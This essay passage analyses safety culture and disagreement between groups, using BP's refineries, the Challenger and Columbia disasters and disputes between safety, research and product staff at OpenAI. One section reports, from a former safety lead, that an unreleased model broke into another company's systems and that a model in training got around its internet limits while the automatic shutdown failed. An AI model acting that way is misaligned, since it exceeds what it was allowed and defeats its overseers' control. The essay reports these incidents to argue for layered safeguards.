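Woehr, Loignon and colleagues (2015), in *Justifying Aggregation with Consensus-Based Constructs*, tested the cut-offs on a large sample of "pseudo teams" made by grouping people at random. They concluded that generally accepted r_wg values can sometimes reflect "pseudo-agreement" between people who are not rating the same team. When ICC(1) is low, it is hard to tell whether a high r_wg reflects real agreement, as in the united company, where r_wg is 0.75 and ICC(1) is near 0.

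ICC(1) is also imprecise when estimated from only four teams, so a company with four functions should report each function's average and spread alongside it. In a small team, one unusual answer can move the average a long way, for example if only four people in a safety team of ten reply. Nijstad and colleagues recommend statistical models that pull unreliable averages toward the overall average, which usually makes them more accurate. But these models make subcultures harder to find, because a small team with unusual views will look more like everyone else.

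### Attitudes and assumptions

Scores on safety climate surveys are related to actual safety. In Zohar and Luria's study, work groups with higher scores behaved more safely (a correlation of 0.38), and factories with higher scores did better in an inspector's audit of hazards such as noise and fire (0.46). But these correlations leave most of the variation unexplained. Most researchers have also tested their questionnaires using only individual scores, and Beus and colleagues (2019) point out that group averages may not have the same properties.

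Surveys are better at recording attitudes than at finding what Schein calls basic assumptions. People rarely think to mention what they take for granted, and whoever writes the questionnaire may take it for granted too. Suppose all four teams at an AI company assume they can fix any fault after release. If the survey has no question about this, it could show a high score and strong agreement without revealing that the teams share a dangerous belief.

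Employees may also agree about what they are supposed to say, as the high score for attention to detail at N-Company suggests. On one oil platform, a survey missed serious trouble.

A survey can still help an investigator decide where to look. Nijstad and colleagues advise researchers who find unexpectedly low agreement to examine how the answers are distributed before discarding a team's data. Two peaks may indicate subgroups. One very low score among high ones may come from a newcomer or someone the team excludes. That person may be worth interviewing first, unless the survey promised anonymity.

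## Whether differences between groups make an organization less safe

When two departments rank safety differently, the difference may stop a warning from reaching people who could act on it, but it may also be the reason somebody noticed the danger. A survey that finds such a difference therefore doesn't show whether a manager should worry about it.

### Lost warnings and extra eyes

Warnings can get lost or misunderstood between two groups even if nobody hides anything. People may not pass on a warning because they don't know whom to tell or expect a bad reception. If they do pass it on, the other group may misread it. For example, a technician who writes that a bearing is "running warm" may mean that someone should stop the machine this week, but the planner who reads the note puts it on the list for the next shutdown. Schein blamed many failures to learn on this kind of misalignment between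 the cultures of operators, engineers and executives.

The opposite argument comes from cybernetics, the study of control systems. In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, which holds that a controller's responses must be at least as varied as the disturbances it must counteract. For example, a thermostat that can only turn on the heating can't cool a house in a heat wave. The organizational psychologist Karl Weick later applied the idea to dangerous technologies. A complex plant can go wrong in many ways, and people who all think alike will overlook the same ones. They are especially likely to miss weak signals, signs of danger that are ambiguous or easy to explain away.

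Differences between groups can make an organization more likely to notice a weak signal, but the warning must still reach someone who can act. Suppose each of four groups has a 30 percent chance of noticing the signal. If the groups think exactly alike, they all notice it or all miss it, so the chance that anyone notices is still 30 percent. If they notice things independently, the chance that at least one group notices is 76 percent (1 − 0.7⁴).

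| Company | Share of warnings that get through | Chance that a signal reaches a decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Four groups that think alike | 90 percent | 27 percent |
| Four independent groups, fair communication | 50 percent | 48 percent |
| Four independent groups, poor communication | 20 percent | 22 percent |

In this example, the varied company does better if at least about a quarter of its warnings get through. The real advantage would be smaller, because groups in one company are never fully independent and more observers also raise more false alarms. But the example suggests that a company with communication problems should usually fix those before trying to remove the differences between groups.

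Stian Antonsen, the Norwegian researcher who complained that safety studies ignore power, similarly recommends that companies aim for a common language and mutual understanding between groups rather than consensus across the organization. He argues that having several perspectives makes it more likely that somebody will detect a weak signal. Maintenance staff and planners could agree, for example, that "urgent" means within two days, but still argue about which repairs are urgent. Antonsen cautions that much of the research behind his advice comes from Scandinavia, where employees have unusually secure jobs and take part in many decisions.

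### Five refineries with one owner

On March 23, 2005, an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, urged BP to appoint an independent panel, which former Secretary of State James Baker chaired. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, examined all five of the company's American refineries. It concentrated on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases rather than slips and falls. Its staff interviewed workers and managers, its consultants inspected the plants, and it gave the workforce a 65-question survey.

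The panel criticized BP for failing to create a "common, unifying process safety culture". It saw little besides signs and logos to suggest that the refineries had the same owner. Cherry Point and Carson had belonged to the oil company ARCO, Whiting and Texas City had belonged to Amoco, and BP had owned Toledo much longer than the others. The table gives some of the survey results. The first three columns of figures cover employees in nine groups whose work affected process safety.

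| Refinery | Said the culture encouraged raising concerns | Believed workers reported minor incidents | Said short-term financial goals did not compromise process safety | Operators who doubted that management cared more about fixing hazards than about blame | Operations managers who doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry Point | 95% | 77% | 83% | 7% | 0% |
| Whiting | 87% | 62% | 69% | 25% | 7% |
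| Carson | 86% | 54% | 80% | 16% | 5% |
| Texas City | 72% | 47% | 56% | 46% | 17% |
| Toledo | 67% | 56% | 54% | 50% | 5% |

The last two columns show that operators and managers at the same refinery could describe it very differently. At Toledo, half the operators doubted that management put fixing hazards before assigning blame, compared with one in twenty operations managers. In interviews, workers there complained that tight budgets kept machinery from being repaired or replaced. Many managers knew about this complaint but said the workers were wrong. Toledo's managers probably didn't hear about every problem the operators knew of, since 52 percent of operators also felt unable to challenge refinery management over process safety without fear of the consequences.

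The gap between operators and managers ranged from 7 percentage points at Cherry Point, which the panel thought had the strongest culture, to 45 at Toledo, whose culture it called weak. This partly supports the view that differences are dangerous, but years of mistrust between Toledo's managers and its union could have produced both the gap and the poor safety culture.

Some of the differences had no apparent benefit. Each unit at Whiting had its own rule for locking and labeling equipment so that nobody could start it during a repair, and this left operators and contractors unsure what to do. Differences between groups help people notice hazards, but contractors who move between units need the locking and labeling rule to be the same in each.

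BP also missed the chance to learn from differences between its refineries. At every refinery except Cherry Point, workers said they often did not hear about incidents in other units, let alone at other refineries. Carson had improved its poor safety culture after three serious incidents in 1998, when its manager obtained money for process safety and insisted that anyone could report a concern without fear. The other refineries might have learned from this, but the sites mostly did not share their experience.

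Two of the panel's findings count against the idea that a more unified culture would make an organization safer. First, the panel found lax operating discipline, tolerance of serious departures from safe practice and apparent complacency at all five refineries, so they already had these weaknesses in common. Second, managers and workers at Texas City agreed about part of the problem, but their agreement had not solved it. In each group the panel listed, between 44 and 61 percent said that workers sometimes worked around a process safety concern instead of reporting it, and the highest figure came from maintenance managers.

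At the Cherry Point refinery, employees and contractors described themselves as one family. They trusted one another, and many lived in the same remote community in Washington State. They also believed that "Cherry Point knows what's best for Cherry Point". A BP audit in 2002 had raised concerns about overdue inspections. Four years later, the panel's consultants found that the refinery had extended the time between tests of its relief valves, which release dangerous pressure, beyond what its own procedure allowed. Some managers quickly rejected this conclusion. Their close agreement encouraged people at the refinery to speak up among themselves, but it may also have made them less willing to listen to outsiders.

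The panel's call for a unifying culture therefore makes most sense as a call for common minimum standards and shared information. Many people at Cherry Point feared that company-wide programs would damage their culture, and a uniform culture near BP's average would have been worse than the one they had. The panel did not investigate the causes of the 2005 accident, so its report cannot show how much the differences contributed to it.

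### Challenger and the danger of agreement

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had stiffened the O-rings, the rubber seals meant to keep hot gas from escaping between segments of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

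*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes the decision as a case of the "normalization of deviance", in which a group gradually comes to accept departures from its own standards as normal. Vaughan had at first thought that managers simply ignored engineers. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". When she studied the original documents, she found that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure.

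The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, so the first damage violated the specifications. Engineers analyzed it and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. That decision set a precedent, and later damage of the same kind seemed to confirm that the joint was behaving as predicted. Flights with little or no damage suggested that repairs had worked. When worse damage appeared, engineers and managers added it to the experience that justified the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared this body of experience to an elastic waistband that expanded to hold larger and larger deviations.

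The most serious warning came in January 1985, a year before the disaster. After a launch that followed three exceptionally cold nights, engineers found that gas had eroded the primary O-ring and reached the secondary one behind it. They realized they needed data on cold and erosion, but the work had low priority because the secondary ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. On the eve of the *Challenger* launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had no test results to support their case. Engineers and managers had shared the same assessment of the risk for years, which weakened the engineers' case when the two groups disagreed.

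NASA's Flight Readiness Review was supposed to catch such mistakes. It had four tiers, was open to all and encouraged participants to challenge one another, but the reviewers at each tier depended on the project's own engineers for information and analysis. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that an organization's structure can hide the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight, even when everybody knows the problem exists. By the earlier arithmetic, four groups of reviewers who rely on one analysis are little more likely to notice its errors than one group.

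### Columbia and the blocked concern

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam struck the left wing of the shuttle *Columbia* about 82 seconds after launch. The damaged shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. This time some engineers had worried about the damage for days while the crew was in orbit.

The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers NASA had assigned to study the strike, asked for pictures of the shuttle in space. Program managers refused because they had already decided that the strike was only a maintenance problem. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, this forced the engineers to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that could have proved it. The board thought managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

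Each higher level of the hierarchy then heard less of the engineers' doubts. Engineers at two NASA centers exchanged worried e-mails that never reached the managers in charge of the mission. The team's briefing, already cut to 40 minutes, became a three-minute item at the managers' meeting. One slide had the reassuring title "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". The fact that the debris was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used in the tests appeared only at the bottom. People at the meeting felt pressure to stay quiet unless the discussion turned to their own specialty.

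Both the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents involved agreement between groups as well as division, so neither problem alone explains either accident. Engineers and managers had come to accept foam strikes over the years, just as they had accepted O-ring damage. Booster engineers had left a record of growing concern before the *Challenger* accident, but the board found no similar record about foam. In that respect, engineers had dissented more before *Challenger*. Their late objections failed in both cases. The board and Vaughan do not provide independent support for each other, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

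As a remedy, the board proposed an independent technical authority that would control safety requirements and decide when to waive them. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Graham Warwick in *Flight International*'s online coverage. The plan would deliberately create a group whose priorities differed from those of program managers, and give it enough power that they could not ignore it.

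NASA's experience after *Challenger* shows why the power mattered. The commission that investigated the accident had also called for an independent safety office, and NASA created one in 1986. But the safety offices at its centers still depended on the programs they oversaw for money, so each program decided how much safety work to buy. At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official held four roles across the center, the shuttle program and headquarters, and was expected to independently assess work that included his own. OpenAI's merger of safety and research raises a similar question about how separate a safety group should be.

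The board took its models from organizations with good records. Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It kept technical authority separate from the managers of cost and schedule. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center, independently checked the US Air Force's launches. Expendable rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time when it was involved, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. These comparisons are encouraging but weak evidence, because the programs also differed in their budgets, staff and equipment, and the board had chosen them for their success.

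### What businesses gain and lose from difference

Studies of business performance offer a broader comparison than accident inquiries can. The best known is *Organization and Environment* (1967), in which Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared ten companies in the plastics, packaged food and container industries. They examined how much departments differed in their goals, their time horizons, how their members dealt with one another and how formal their structure was. Researchers might plan in years and discuss ideas freely, for example, while factory staff plan in days and follow strict rules. They called these differences "differentiation". They used "integration" to mean how well departments worked together when the job required it, not the shared culture described by the integration view.

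Differences between departments usually made cooperation harder. But in the plastics industry, where products and technology were changing quickly, the most successful companies had departments that differed sharply but cooperated closely. They relied on coordinators who understood the outlook of several departments and whose influence came largely from their knowledge. Managers also worked through conflicts openly instead of smoothing them over. In the more stable container industry, the successful company had departments that differed much less, and senior managers did most of the coordinating.

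This suggests that the right amount of difference between groups depends on how fast conditions change. Frontier AI companies seem to resemble the plastics firms more than the container firms. But the sample was small, and departments may cooperate more easily when a firm is already doing well.

Corritore, Goldberg and Srivastava asked a related question in *Duality in Diversity* (2020). They used employees' reviews of nearly 500 publicly traded American companies on the website Glassdoor. A computer model identified the cultural topics that each review discussed, which allowed the researchers to separate two kinds of variety:

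- **Interpersonal variety** is high when different employees describe the culture differently. Half might write only about caution, for instance, and half only about speed.
- **Intrapersonal variety** is high when each employee describes the culture in many ways, so that the same person might write about caution, speed and several other things.

Companies whose employees differed more from one another in their ideas (interpersonal variety) tended to be less profitable afterward, which the researchers attributed to poorer coordination. Companies whose employees each held a wider range of ideas (intrapersonal variety) tended to have higher market valuations and more successful patents. A firm could therefore have a wide range of ideas without splitting its staff into opposing groups, if individual employees held several of those ideas.

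People who review their employers are not a random sample, and an employee who writes only about speed may still care about caution. The measure also does not show whether disagreement is between departments or scattered through the company.

Both studies measured business results, not safety. Profits can rise for years while a company postpones maintenance, so financial success doesn't show that a company is careful. The studies are more useful for what they suggest about coordination. If people can hold more than one outlook, for example, a company could move staff between safety and product work so that each group includes people who understand the other. Naval Reactors does something similar by regularly sending key headquarters staff to work in the field.

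### When differences are useful

The evidence suggests that a difference between groups is more likely to prevent an accident than to cause one when people have open channels for raising concerns, others respect dissent, and someone with authority is obliged to answer.

People will use a channel for raising concerns only if they know about it and trust it. BP had a confidential hotline run by an outside company, but most of the hourly workers whom the Baker Panel interviewed had never heard of it, and some of the others doubted that it was anonymous. The hotline received two process safety concerns from the five refineries in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006. A channel also has to convey the substance of a concern. The *Columbia* engineers could brief their superiors, but the shortened version that reached top managers left out much of what worried the engineers.

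Respecting dissent takes more than permitting it, because a junior employee who may object at any time still has to interrupt a meeting that seems ready to move on. Naval Reactors shifted some of that burden to management, which was responsible for a thorough and critical examination when nobody offered a minority opinion. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board similarly recommended that leaders play devil's advocate when everyone agrees. This could become a ritual if the leader has already decided, so it works best when the discussion can still change the decision.

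The duty to answer warnings is the easiest condition to neglect, because collecting them can feel like dealing with them. At Texas City, an internal audit in 2003 criticized a culture of blame. In January 2005, two months before the disaster, a consultant's study reported unclear responsibilities and inadequate training. The refinery's business plan for 2005 listed the risk that the site "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". The refinery had started several programs to improve its culture, but the panel judged them largely ineffective. Many parts of BP shared responsibility for process safety, but none had much influence on the most important decisions about the refineries.

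Most of this evidence comes from inquiries held after a disaster. Other organizations may have had the same faults without having a disaster, so it is uncertain how much each condition reduces the risk. A duty to answer warnings also has drawbacks. If every warning automatically stopped work, people would hesitate to raise minor ones and managers would look for ways around the rule. The person who answers must therefore be free to reject a warning, but should have to give reasons that the people who raised it can challenge.

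At the AI company with the unclear cyberattack test, the safety team could send its full result, including its doubts, to an executive who is not responsible for the launch date. The researchers could add why they think the test is unsound. Before the release, the executive would have to decide whether to delay it, order another test or go ahead, and explain the choice in writing to both teams. The two teams might still disagree about the test, and that disagreement could help them notice a fault in the next one.

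## Differences between research, product, policy and safety teams at AI companies

Since 2019, people at OpenAI have described disputes similar to the imaginary one between teams over the cyberattack test. Their accounts suggest that safety staff and commercial staff disagreed about how much care a model needed before release. There is less evidence about research and policy teams, and some of it contradicts the idea that each function has its own attitude to risk.

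### What each function has reason to care about

In the table, "documented" means a published account supports the entry for at least some people at OpenAI. "Inferred" means the entry is a guess based on the nature of the job.

| Function | What its members are rewarded for | Whose approval they seek | What they count as a safety failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Making models more capable (documented) | Other researchers, including those at rival companies (inferred) | A model that its developers cannot control (documented for some) |
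| Product | Getting products to market and making money (documented) | Customers and executives (inferred) | A fault that harms users or drives them away (inferred) |
| Policy | Laws and agreements that the company can live with (inferred) | Officials, legislators and executives (inferred) | A broken promise, or an incident that brings stricter rules (inferred) |
| Safety | Finding dangers and getting them fixed (inferred) | Safety specialists inside and outside the company (inferred) | A release or a test without enough precautions (documented) |

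Researchers' rewards are the best documented. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for the few people who can advance the technology has pushed the pay of the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Their employers also let them celebrate their successes and disparage rivals on X, where other researchers can judge them. They resemble Charlie the mechanic, who cared what other mechanics thought of his brakes, but they can move to a competitor far more easily than most mechanics can.

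The evidence on product staff is a brief description in Fortune (2024), which says OpenAI's commercial teams are dedicated to getting new products into the market and making money. Policy jobs vary more. Until October 2024, Miles Brundage led an OpenAI team that thought about policies to help both the company and society (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). A lobbyist at the same company might succeed by getting a clause removed from a bill that Brundage's team would have supported.

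Safety staff also do different jobs. Trust-and-safety teams deal with people who misuse today's products, and they might see a wave of fraud as the most urgent failure. Alignment researchers study how to make future models act as intended, and they might worry more about a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

Shared financial interests may reduce the differences between the four functions. If employees in all four hold shares in the company, they all gain when it grows. A safety researcher who asks for a delay may therefore be arguing against her own financial interest as well as against the product team.

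### From "tribes" to resignations

In 2019 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to his staff about rival "tribes" within the company, according to the journalist Karen Hao. A summary of her book *Empire of AI* by the website Intelligibberish (2026) names three factions: Exploratory Research, which pushed capabilities forward; Safety, which tried to prevent catastrophic risks; and Startup, which wanted to sell products as fast as possible.

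The email is useful evidence because Altman had no obvious reason to exaggerate the divisions among his own employees. He also wrote it three years before ChatGPT made the company famous, so the later quarrels cannot have influenced it. The three factions correspond roughly to research, safety and product teams, with none for policy. But a person could belong to a faction without working in the matching department.

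Hao also remembers something closer to fragmentation. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, she recalls a joke from the company's early days that every employee would give a different answer about what it was trying to do. They would also disagree about the meaning of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which the company was founded to build. People who disagree about what AGI is can hardly share a view of how dangerous it is. Nothing in the joke suggests that the answers varied by department.

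OpenAI employees were still arguing about safety before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, as Victor, Palazzolo and Gardizy reported in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI 'Safety'*. He returned five days later. According to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, it became clear almost immediately that a vast majority of employees preferred to work at a more traditional startup. If so, most employees agreed with one another and the cautious group was a minority. But employees who wanted Altman back may have been protecting their jobs and the value of their shares, or may have trusted him more than the board.

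By 2024 the disputes concerned particular products. Unnamed sources told Fortune of friction between the commercial teams and the teams that checked whether products posed undue risks, such as helping someone make biological weapons. Pressure to release the models GPT-4o and o1 strained the research and safety teams. Many employees thought o1 was not ready, but Altman pushed to launch it to strengthen OpenAI's reputation as a leader in AI. In this account the chief executive overruled employees who may have come from several teams, so the dispute was as much about rank as about department.

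The best-known complaint came from Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who resigned the same week, led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems.

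Leike also said that his team had been "struggling for compute", meaning the computing power it needed for experiments. Lawfare points out that OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 percent of its computing resources, so records of what the team received would show whether leaders had put other work first. Without that promise, the complaint would prove little, because every AI research team wants more computing power.

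Fortune (2024) suggested that a clash between generations of employees could also explain such conflicts. Hundreds of people had joined OpenAI since it launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022, many of them from product, sales and marketing. Earlier employees tended to come from AI research or safety, and had joined a noncommercial laboratory. The effect of an employee's function is therefore hard to separate from the effect of when they joined. A product manager hired in 2023 may be impatient because of her job, or because the company was already a fast-growing business when she arrived. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing product staff who joined before and after ChatGPT's launch, if enough of them joined before it.

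Resignations can also make a company look more united. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was reported as estimating that nearly half of the company's staff working on AGI safety had left (Fortune, 2024). Suppose a company has 100 employees, 30 of whom think it releases models too quickly, and 15 of them leave. If all their replacements are content with the pace, the share of critics falls from 30 to 15 percent, and a climate survey would show an improvement even though nobody has changed their mind.

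### Where the safety team reports

After Leike and Sutskever left, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Aaronson, who was a member, wrote at the time in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting the team up and merging it into other teams. Critics took this as a sign that OpenAI was not serious about safety, but The Information reported that others in the industry saw a case for safety researchers working alongside core AI researchers.

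OpenAI went further in July 2026, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after two years in the post, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Altman also told employees that he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and data center construction, according to *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* (Palazzolo and Efrati).

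Merging safety and research teams has advantages. Safety specialists who work beside the people training a model can notice a problem while it is still easy to fix, and can suggest a different method instead of testing the finished product. The two groups may also learn each other's language, as Antonsen recommended for industrial firms. And researchers may take a colleague's warning more seriously than one from a separate department.

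The main disadvantage of putting safety and research under one leader is that her superiors may never learn about disputes between the two teams. Separate leaders have to take a dispute they cannot settle to someone above them both, whereas a shared leader can settle it herself. NASA's safety offices had a similar weakness when their funding came from the programs they were supposed to check. The comparison is imperfect because a head of research is not necessarily responsible for launch dates. But research leaders also want their models to succeed, and a single budget makes it easier to take people or computers from safety work when a project falls behind.

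The reorganization has not stopped safety tests from blocking a release. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra less than three months after the reorganization because the model failed the company's safety tests. This is better evidence than an organization chart, since the decision had a commercial cost. It does not settle the question, because the response to an obvious failure is weak evidence of how the merged department would treat an unclear result.

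### Trial and error, or layers of protection

The most detailed criticism of OpenAI's culture came from David Robinson, who led transparency work in its safety team before resigning and publishing an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, he led the writing of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken".

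Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing a product, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He accepted that the company had thrived this way but argued that the method "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as models become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays much of the essay as TechCrunch quoted it.

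Iterative deployment makes sense when mistakes do little harm, because real users find faults that laboratory tests would miss. It can stop making sense as models become more capable. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of causing an accident that costs $1 million, for an expected loss of $100,000. The company learns from experience and halves the risk for its next model, but that model is more capable, and an accident with it would cost $10 million. The expected loss is now $500,000, even though the company has become better at preventing accidents. If an accident is irreversible, the company might have no chance to learn from it.

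Robinson proposed that AI companies instead work "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one human error could not lead to disaster. If three independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, all three will fail together only one time in a thousand. But three AI monitors built from the same model might all miss the same trick, like the NASA reviewers who relied on one analysis.

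Robinson had two recent examples from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone at OpenAI knowing. OpenAI strengthened its controls, but then a model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically as designed, so only one of the two layers of protection worked.

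An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He added that it was strengthening the security of its testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving live monitoring. The shelved Astra launch supports the claim about holding models back. But tightening monitoring after a breach is an example of what Robinson criticized, which is finding a problem and then improving the safeguards.

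The reply also left out staffing. Robinson wrote that in three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, running nuclear reactors or protecting the financial system. If he is right, this may help explain the company's habits. Programmers learn their trade on products they can repair after release, while reactor engineers learn that some faults must never occur. A company that hires almost entirely programmers will probably absorb their standards without anyone deciding to adopt them. But Robinson probably didn't meet everyone at such a large company, and OpenAI could easily publish how many of its employees have experience in those other fields.

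Part of Robinson's essay supports the integration view, although the essay is often read as a case of safety staff against everyone else. He blamed a culture of speed that included his own team, saying that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. On this account, safety and product staff shared a habit of hurrying, although many of the safety staff may have disliked it. If so, asking employees whether they approve of the pace would reveal a division that might not be visible from watching them work.

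### Researchers and the company's politics

The clearest recent conflict between functions at OpenAI was over politics. Greg Brockman, the company's president, abandoned plans to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry after some researchers openly criticized the group. Curi also reports that researchers and other employees say they helped shift the company from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. OpenAI recently supported a bill in Illinois on transparency and, at the last moment, one in California on independent audits.

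Researchers have this influence because they are hard to replace. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must make safety a priority and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. A leading researcher who disagrees with the company can take rare skills to a competitor, which gives them more leverage than a policy specialist who can write a memo. Van Maanen and Barley's Scottish programmers also protected their customs because nobody else understood their work. At OpenAI, people with this power apparently used it to change the policy of the whole company as well as to protect their own way of working.

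How much they changed is less certain. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company has a lot of internal debate, but that what "ultimately drives our policy positions" is what it sees in its own technology and how fast its capabilities advance. Curi also says that executives have adapted to a political backlash and more scrutiny of safety incidents. Since some regulation seems inevitable, companies would rather shape the rules than resist them. All three explanations could be true. Employees who campaigned for a change tend to notice their own part in it, and a company has reason to present its decisions as its own.

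The change also made the policy team's work harder. Sources told Curi that Washington policymakers were frustrated with AI companies that sometimes opposed proposals and sometimes supported them. One source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling the company an incredible partner and pointing to an agreement it had recently signed with the president.

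Researchers think a company behaves well when it changes its position after learning more about a danger. A professional negotiator may see the same change as a failure, because officials will not make concessions to a company whose staff might reject the deal next month. Like the researchers, the negotiator can be concerned about safety, since a government that has stopped trusting a company's promises may also stop believing its warnings.

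In this dispute, some of the people at OpenAI who were rewarded for making models more capable were asking for outside control, so it was not simply a case of researchers pressing ahead and safety staff holding them back. We may be able to infer what researchers work on from how they are paid, but not what they fear. In September 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about what AI developers are building and what to do about it. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls it the most candid statement from a frontier company that year. Pachocki was also among the more than 1,000 people who backed the Pacing the Frontier petition.

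OpenAI has limits on dissent, however. On October 1, 2026, it dismissed three safety or alignment researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they broke its policies and damaged the trust its work requires. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist until July, accepted that safety researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets. But he argued that OpenAI had disclosed too little, since whether such a severe step was justified depended on what kind of information was involved. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell whether the company punished a security breach or discouraged criticism. Some employees may conclude that speaking up is risky, and it will be harder to get honest survey answers from them.

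### Details withheld from a safety team

Most disagreements between teams are too small to lead to a resignation or press coverage. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic, 2022) looked for these everyday disagreements in half-hour interviews with eight people who dealt with the possible harms of AI and other complex systems. The interviewees included a safety lead at a large autonomous-vehicle company, a research scientist at a large software company, several consultants and a professor.

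One systems engineer complained that other engineers might not share every detail with a safety team because they considered systems engineers not "technical enough". The chemists at Eastern similarly doubted that outsiders could judge their laboratories. A safety team that receives incomplete information may ask basic questions or raise alarms about problems the engineers have already solved, which makes it seem less competent and gives the engineers another reason to leave it out.

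Another interviewee said that everyone at the company was expected to think about safety, but then mentioned that a designer on the team was usually left out of discussions of hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". The designer might have known best how customers would misunderstand the product.

Incentives to look for hazards varied between organizations. Formal hazard analysis was common mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere people often skipped it because it took too long, and some organizations discouraged it because a written record of a danger may make it harder to deny responsibility later. One consultant complained that some clients analyzed hazards mainly to placate newer employees. But one company had paid a bonus to any employee who reported a possible failure that later occurred. This rewards foresight, but an employee whose warning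 prevented the failure would receive nothing.

The fast pace of work made safety work difficult even where people wanted to be careful. One participant had introduced a new method of hazard analysis at a company, but although the company appreciated the thinking behind it, the method was too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said the work never ended because systems changed by the time a team had reviewed them. Robinson's account of sprinting suggests that a frontier company had the same problem four years later.

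The interviews are best used to suggest questions for further study. The researchers approached 37 people through personal contacts, and only eight took part. Two of them asked to see the interview questions in advance to get approval to speak. None described a frontier AI company, and only one person complained about withheld details. A researcher could test that complaint by comparing what engineers know about a model before launch with what the safety team has received. This would be more reliable than asking either group whether they communicate well.

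### People who leave and people who stay

Leike, Kokotajlo and Robinson had all left OpenAI when they made their criticisms, and many of the other accounts come from sources the reporters did not name. People who resign over safety are likely to be more worried than colleagues who remain. Unnamed sources may have a grievance or want to embarrass a rival, and readers cannot check what jobs they do, which they would need to know to judge whether norms vary by job.

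Many of the 146 comments on Robinson's essay on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, questioned his motives instead of his argument. Some said that critics like him develop a conscience only after they have made their money. Elsewhere, some readers wanted people who resign from AI companies to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said that the decision to speak was his alone.

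Owning shares is a reason for caution, but it does not clearly favor one side. A former employee who still owns shares loses money if the criticism hurts the company. Current employees have at least as much reason to stay silent, and one defender of Robinson pointed out that people without savings can rarely afford to speak freely. Whether Robinson became rich is also irrelevant to whether an alarm failed to shut down a model.

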